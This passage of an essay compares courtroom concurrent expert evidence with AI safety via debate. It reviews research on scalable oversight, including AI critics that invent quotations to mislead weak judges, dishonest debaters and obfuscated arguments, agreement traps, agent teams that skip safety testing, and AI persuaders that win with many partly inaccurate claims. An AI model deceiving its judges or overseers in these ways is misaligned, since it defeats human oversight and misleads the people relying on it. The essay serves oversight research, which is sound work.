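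Rebuttals were more useful here than in Elasky's experiments, but only with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations and accuse the other debater of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the other debater reply made this judge more reliable and raised the accuracy of the solutions, but it made no difference with the normal judge.

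The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They used the correct answers to reward the critic when the judge accepted right solutions and rejected wrong ones. In a separate test, the critic had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway.

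## How closely the courtroom procedure resembles AI debate

Several writers on AI debate have compared it to a trial. When OpenAI introduced the method in 2018, it likened the debaters to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". The lawyer Mester, in *Arguing for the Truth?*, noted that debate resembles adversarial litigation. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on the rules of evidence. American courts exclude some relevant evidence because it could mislead a jury or prejudice it unfairly. The post suggests training AI debaters not to make arguments of that kind, or having a mediator remove them before the judge sees the debate. A reader asked why anyone should think the rules of evidence had evolved towards truth. The author replied that truth was their stated aim, but that isn't evidence that they achieve it.

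None of these writers discusses concurrent evidence, and there seems to be no published comparison of it with AI debate. The table below therefore compares only the two sets of rules, and the comparison has not been tested. Most rows have exceptions because judges run joint sessions in different ways and researchers keep changing the rules of debate.

| Feature | Concurrent evidence | AI debate |
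|---|---|---|
| Who asks the questions | The judge, the lawyers and the other experts | Mainly the opposing debater, and in some versions the judge |
| What a speaker gains by winning | Usually nothing directly, though a reputation for winning may bring more work | The reward that training aims to increase |
| Duty | A duty to the court that comes before the client's interests | None, because the designers expect honesty to win |
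| Private meeting | Usual, followed by a joint report | None in the original game |
| Freedom to concede | Experts may change their opinions at any time | Many versions make debaters defend a position throughout |
| Who selects the speakers | Each party selects its own | The developer, who often uses two copies of one model |
| The judge's knowledge | Less than the experts', though some judges sit with specialist assessors | Less than the debaters', and the judge may be a weaker AI model |
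| The judge's right to intervene | Broad | None in the original game, some in later versions |
| Copying, resetting or retraining a speaker | Impossible | Possible |

### Finding the question for the judge

In both procedures, a judge who cannot find the flaw in an argument alone relies on an equally informed opponent to find it. Barnes and Christiano's earlier progress report on debate explains the need for an opponent with an example that would suit a courtroom. A physicist paid by a layperson according to how good the answers look would have an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones.

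An opponent's objection helps the judge only if it is easier to check than to find. In *Streetmap v Google*, Lonie objected that Smith's average for January already included the figures for June. Roth might never have noticed this, but he could confirm it without expertise by counting months. The AI reviewer in Brown-Cohen's programming example similarly replaced a question that needed expertise with one that didn't, by pointing out that the program used a different version of a library.

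The opponent also has to know roughly what the speaker knows. Barnes and Christiano assumed that two copies of a model would have roughly the same knowledge, so each could predict the other's answers. A reader of their report objected that each copy might spend its effort on its own side of the argument and learn little about the other's. Opposing experts in court usually start with less knowledge in common because, even if their training is similar, they have seen different documents. Disclosure rules and joint conferences reduce this difference but don't eliminate it.

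A developer can give both AI debaters the same material, but a court can't be sure that two experts have seen everything relevant that the parties hold. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two language models argued that different suspects in a story were guilty. Both used the same fixed pool of evidence, and neither could invent facts or save new evidence for the rebuttals.

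Even a good objection fails if the judge does not examine it. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to find out whether an AI judge treats a critique as a chance to verify something or merely as "testimony". The same distinction matters in court, where a judge may accept an expert's criticism because the expert is eminent. Eminence gives the judge little help when an equally eminent expert disagrees.

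The amount of help a judge can ask for varies more in debate than in court. In the original game, the judge could not ask for any, but the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could share their current beliefs with the debaters, ask questions and make specific requests. That is closer to what Australian judges do, but a judge's questions may not help, since Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from them in preliminary tests.

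### Rivalry and cooperation

Concurrent evidence is meant to reduce rivalry between experts, whereas AI debate relies on rivalry to expose mistakes, so the two can fail in different ways. An expert in a joint session may notice a flaw and keep quiet, out of politeness or because nobody asked, so the judge needs to draw criticism out. An AI critic rewarded for winning is unlikely to hold back out of politeness, but it may object to things that are not wrong, as the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained did when it quibbled over wording. The judge of an AI debate therefore needs to separate valid objections from invalid ones.

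Some AI systems of this kind do not depend on rivalry. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method much closer to a joint conference, though they modelled it on mediation rather than courts. Two AI consultants start with different answers to an expert-level question, at least one of which is right. In each round, they read each other's arguments and identify the crux, the disputed premise or step that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

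The judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with a debate in which neither consultant could concede. Choosing at random between the two starting answers would have been right about half the time, so that debate seems to have helped the judges no more than a list of the two answers would have.

The improvement may not have come from judges understanding the questions better. In their mathematical analysis, Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the consultants agree on, so accuracy depends mainly on how often the consultants settle on the right answer, and much less on the judge. If they settle on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", the judge will almost certainly be wrong too. Edmond saw the same danger in his imagined meeting of three neurosurgeons, but researchers who know the right answers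 can count how often it happens.

The method also assumes that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues argue that debate would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but this seems too favourable to their method. A dishonest consultant could persuade an honest one to agree, leaving the judge with no objection to consider, whereas in a debate the honest side would still be objecting. The experiment supports conferences between experts who want to find the right answer, but it gives little reason to trust a conference when one of them wants to hide it.

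### Copies and repeated hearings

A saved copy of an AI debater can answer new questions without knowing how the argument has developed, but a court cannot question an earlier copy of a witness. It can quote an expert's report or previous testimony, which makes some changes of position obvious, but an old document contains only answers to questions its author thought of. Unlike the saved copy, each expert in a joint session hears the whole discussion before answering, so an evasive expert can choose whichever definition of a disputed term has become most convenient.

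*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which a debater could use transparency tools to look for signs of deception in its opponent's internal workings. The closest equivalent in court is a party's right to see an expert's instructions and data. These may show how the expert reached an opinion, but not whether the expert believes it.

A developer can also repeat the debate, swap the sides, or retrain the debaters after finding that they misled the judge. The courts' closest equivalent to training is the market for experts. Lawyers hire witnesses who have done well before, so an expert who persuades judges tends to get more work, whether or not the expert's opinions were right. The market therefore rewards persuasion, as AI debate does explicitly, but more slowly and less reliably. The expert's duty to the court is supposed to counteract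 this incentive.

Using two copies of one model as the debaters prevents the shopping for experts that Jessel described, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely. Opposing experts may have learned from different people, whereas the copies have had exactly the same training, so a debater may miss the same error as its opponent even when it has every reason to attack.

### An obfuscated argument in court

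Suppose an engineer uses a computer model with several hundred steps to argue that a dam failed because of bad maintenance. The opposing engineer is confident the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the mistake.

A joint session could help if the mistake depends on a disputed assumption. The judge could ask both engineers to list their inputs and then run the model with each other's figures. If changing the assumed strength of the concrete reverses the result, the dispute is mainly about its strength, and other evidence may settle it.

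But if the engineers agree on the inputs and neither can find the faulty step, questioning them together will not reveal it. The judge could go through the model line by line and hear two honest experts say that each line was almost certainly right. Their agreement would make the argument look stronger than it is. A longer session would help only if it gave someone time to find the mistake.

The opposing engineer can still argue against the conclusion without finding the error behind it. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in a physics debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. The honest side was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, apparently because its conclusion would have allowed perpetual motion, but could not identify the error. A judge in court can weigh an independent argument like this against the other side's whole case. The debate researchers wanted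 to avoid such comparisons, because a judge who doesn't understand either argument may choose badly, and to have the result depend on one small claim that the judge could check.

An expert may also have good reasons that are hard to explain. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step. Some of that confidence comes from experience with similar cases. A joint session lets an expert describe that experience, whereas a debate that breaks everything into small claims may leave it out. But the judge is then trusting the expert's instinct, and the procedure was meant to reduce the need for that trust.

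*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, as in prover-estimator debate. The critic can dispute one of these, or win by showing that the argument is not stable enough. The critic does not need to know where the errors are.

Their example, like the drug studies example, concerns a majority of published papers. If an expert says that 12 of 18 papers support a false conclusion, at least three of the 12 must be wrong or not support it, so a critic who picks five of the 12 at random has an 84% chance of including a bad one. If the expert instead cites 50 of 99 papers, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and a critic who picks five of the 50 has only a 10% chance of including it. The critic could win this debate by pointing out how narrow the majority is.

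Each disputed claim may also need breaking down. With the two-thirds majority, a critic who picks one claim at random has at least a one in four chance of following the error at each level. Over three levels, that minimum falls to one in 64, and a developer would then need about 190 runs for a 95% chance of reaching the error at least once. If each claim has 18 parts, this is still far fewer than the 5,832 claims at the bottom of the argument. A court could not normally repeat the process like this, because it hears its experts once.

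Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy under these rules, whatever the other does. They also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts on individual claims can find the error with substantially fewer verdicts. Joint questioning is less formal than this model, and a judge may notice patterns that separate verdicts would not reveal, but changing who asks the questions does not by itself avoid this limit.

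Courts could borrow the idea that a fragile argument deserves suspicion, but they could not adopt the rule in full. Some true claims depend on ten separate facts, and a claimant should not lose just because the argument needs that many. The judge would still benefit from asking each expert how many assumptions would have to be wrong before the conclusion changed.

### When colleagues review each other's work

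Two studies from 2026 bear on parts of the comparison, though neither tested debate. The first, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the available data, so the agents had to choose between them.

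A manager agent divided the work among eight programming agents. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of the sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each part of the program. They tried having separate reviewers, the other programmers, or the manager do the reviewing, and also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap. A group chat nearly closed it for Mythos Preview but did not help Opus 4.6.

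Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger when they found one. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams on this task. On a second task, a news recommender, they accounted for only 16%, which was not significant. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements.

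Colleagues who can criticise each other may not do so, and some of Edmond's interviewees described this kind of reticence. A judge could respond by giving each expert a definite task. In *Fluor v ZPMC*, for example, Edwards-Stuart planned to ask each expert to explain why the other was wrong.

The study does not show that AI debate fails, because its agents were cooperating on a shared task, had no opposing positions and received no reward for finding a mistake. Debate does reward finding mistakes, so it may avoid the problem of nobody taking responsibility. The safety score also reflected a choice between two goals rather than the answer to a factual question, so a low-scoring team had not necessarily missed an error that a critic could have proved.

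### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied how well AI systems persuade people when nobody argues back. In most of their experiments, a participant discussed a British policy proposal by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters, and were still 4.1 points ahead after debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies.

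The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The limit reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no connection with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

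A judge should therefore not treat a long, well-informed answer from a single AI adviser as a sign that it is right, especially in consultancy. Debates also seem to need length limits, since a debater could otherwise make more claims than its opponent has room to answer. Equal limits may not be enough, because refuting a claim often takes more words than making it. Barnes and Christiano's rule that each round should deal with only one disputed claim addresses this problem more directly.

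However, the study did not test whether an equally capable AI opponent could expose the inaccurate claims. It mainly measured changes of opinion about policy, so there was no correct verdict to compare the results with. The effect also shrank greatly over the following months. The study did not test courtrooms either, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that face-to-face settings, including courtrooms, may favour human persuaders more or less than text does. A judge also has time to reread documents and can question a second expert.

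### Lessons to test in each direction

The most promising courtroom feature to test in AI debate is a written joint statement. Before arguing, two debaters would list the claims they agreed on, the claims they disputed and the assumption behind each dispute. Barnes and Christiano similarly suggested that cross-examination could establish a pool of agreed claims before the main debate. They told judges to accept anything both debaters agreed on, because they assumed at least one debater was completely honest. That assumption is risky when both debaters are copies of a model with the same mistaken belief.

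An experiment could put errors into solutions to mathematical or programming problems, then compare debates with and without a joint statement. Both versions should have the same total word limit, so that the statement does not help just by giving the judge more to read. The researchers should measure judges' accuracy and how many of the planted errors end up in the list of agreed claims. Another version could have a separate model check a random sample of those claims. If the statement makes judges more accurate but also hides more errors, this check might catch some of those errors while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

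The order of argument matters too. A statement written before the debaters criticise each other might record only what they already believed, while one written afterwards might reflect who was more persuasive. Researchers could test both, just as courts have tried holding conferences before and after experts write their reports.

England's 2013 direction let the judge summarise the experts' positions and ask them to correct the summary. An AI judge could also try this before giving its verdict. But the unsuccessful judges in Elasky's experiments often summarised a criticism instead of checking it, so the summary would need to come with a specific check, such as running the disputed line of code.

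Courts could also try changes based on debate research. Besides asking how fragile each argument is, a judge could imitate the questioning of an earlier copy by collecting written answers before the joint session. In the invented valuation dispute, both valuers would state whether their capitalisation rates included anything for the risk of empty floors, before knowing whether the judge planned to ask about the rent or the rate. If B later gave a different answer, A could point to the written one and ask what had changed. B might have a good explanation, so the inconsistency alone should not decide the case.
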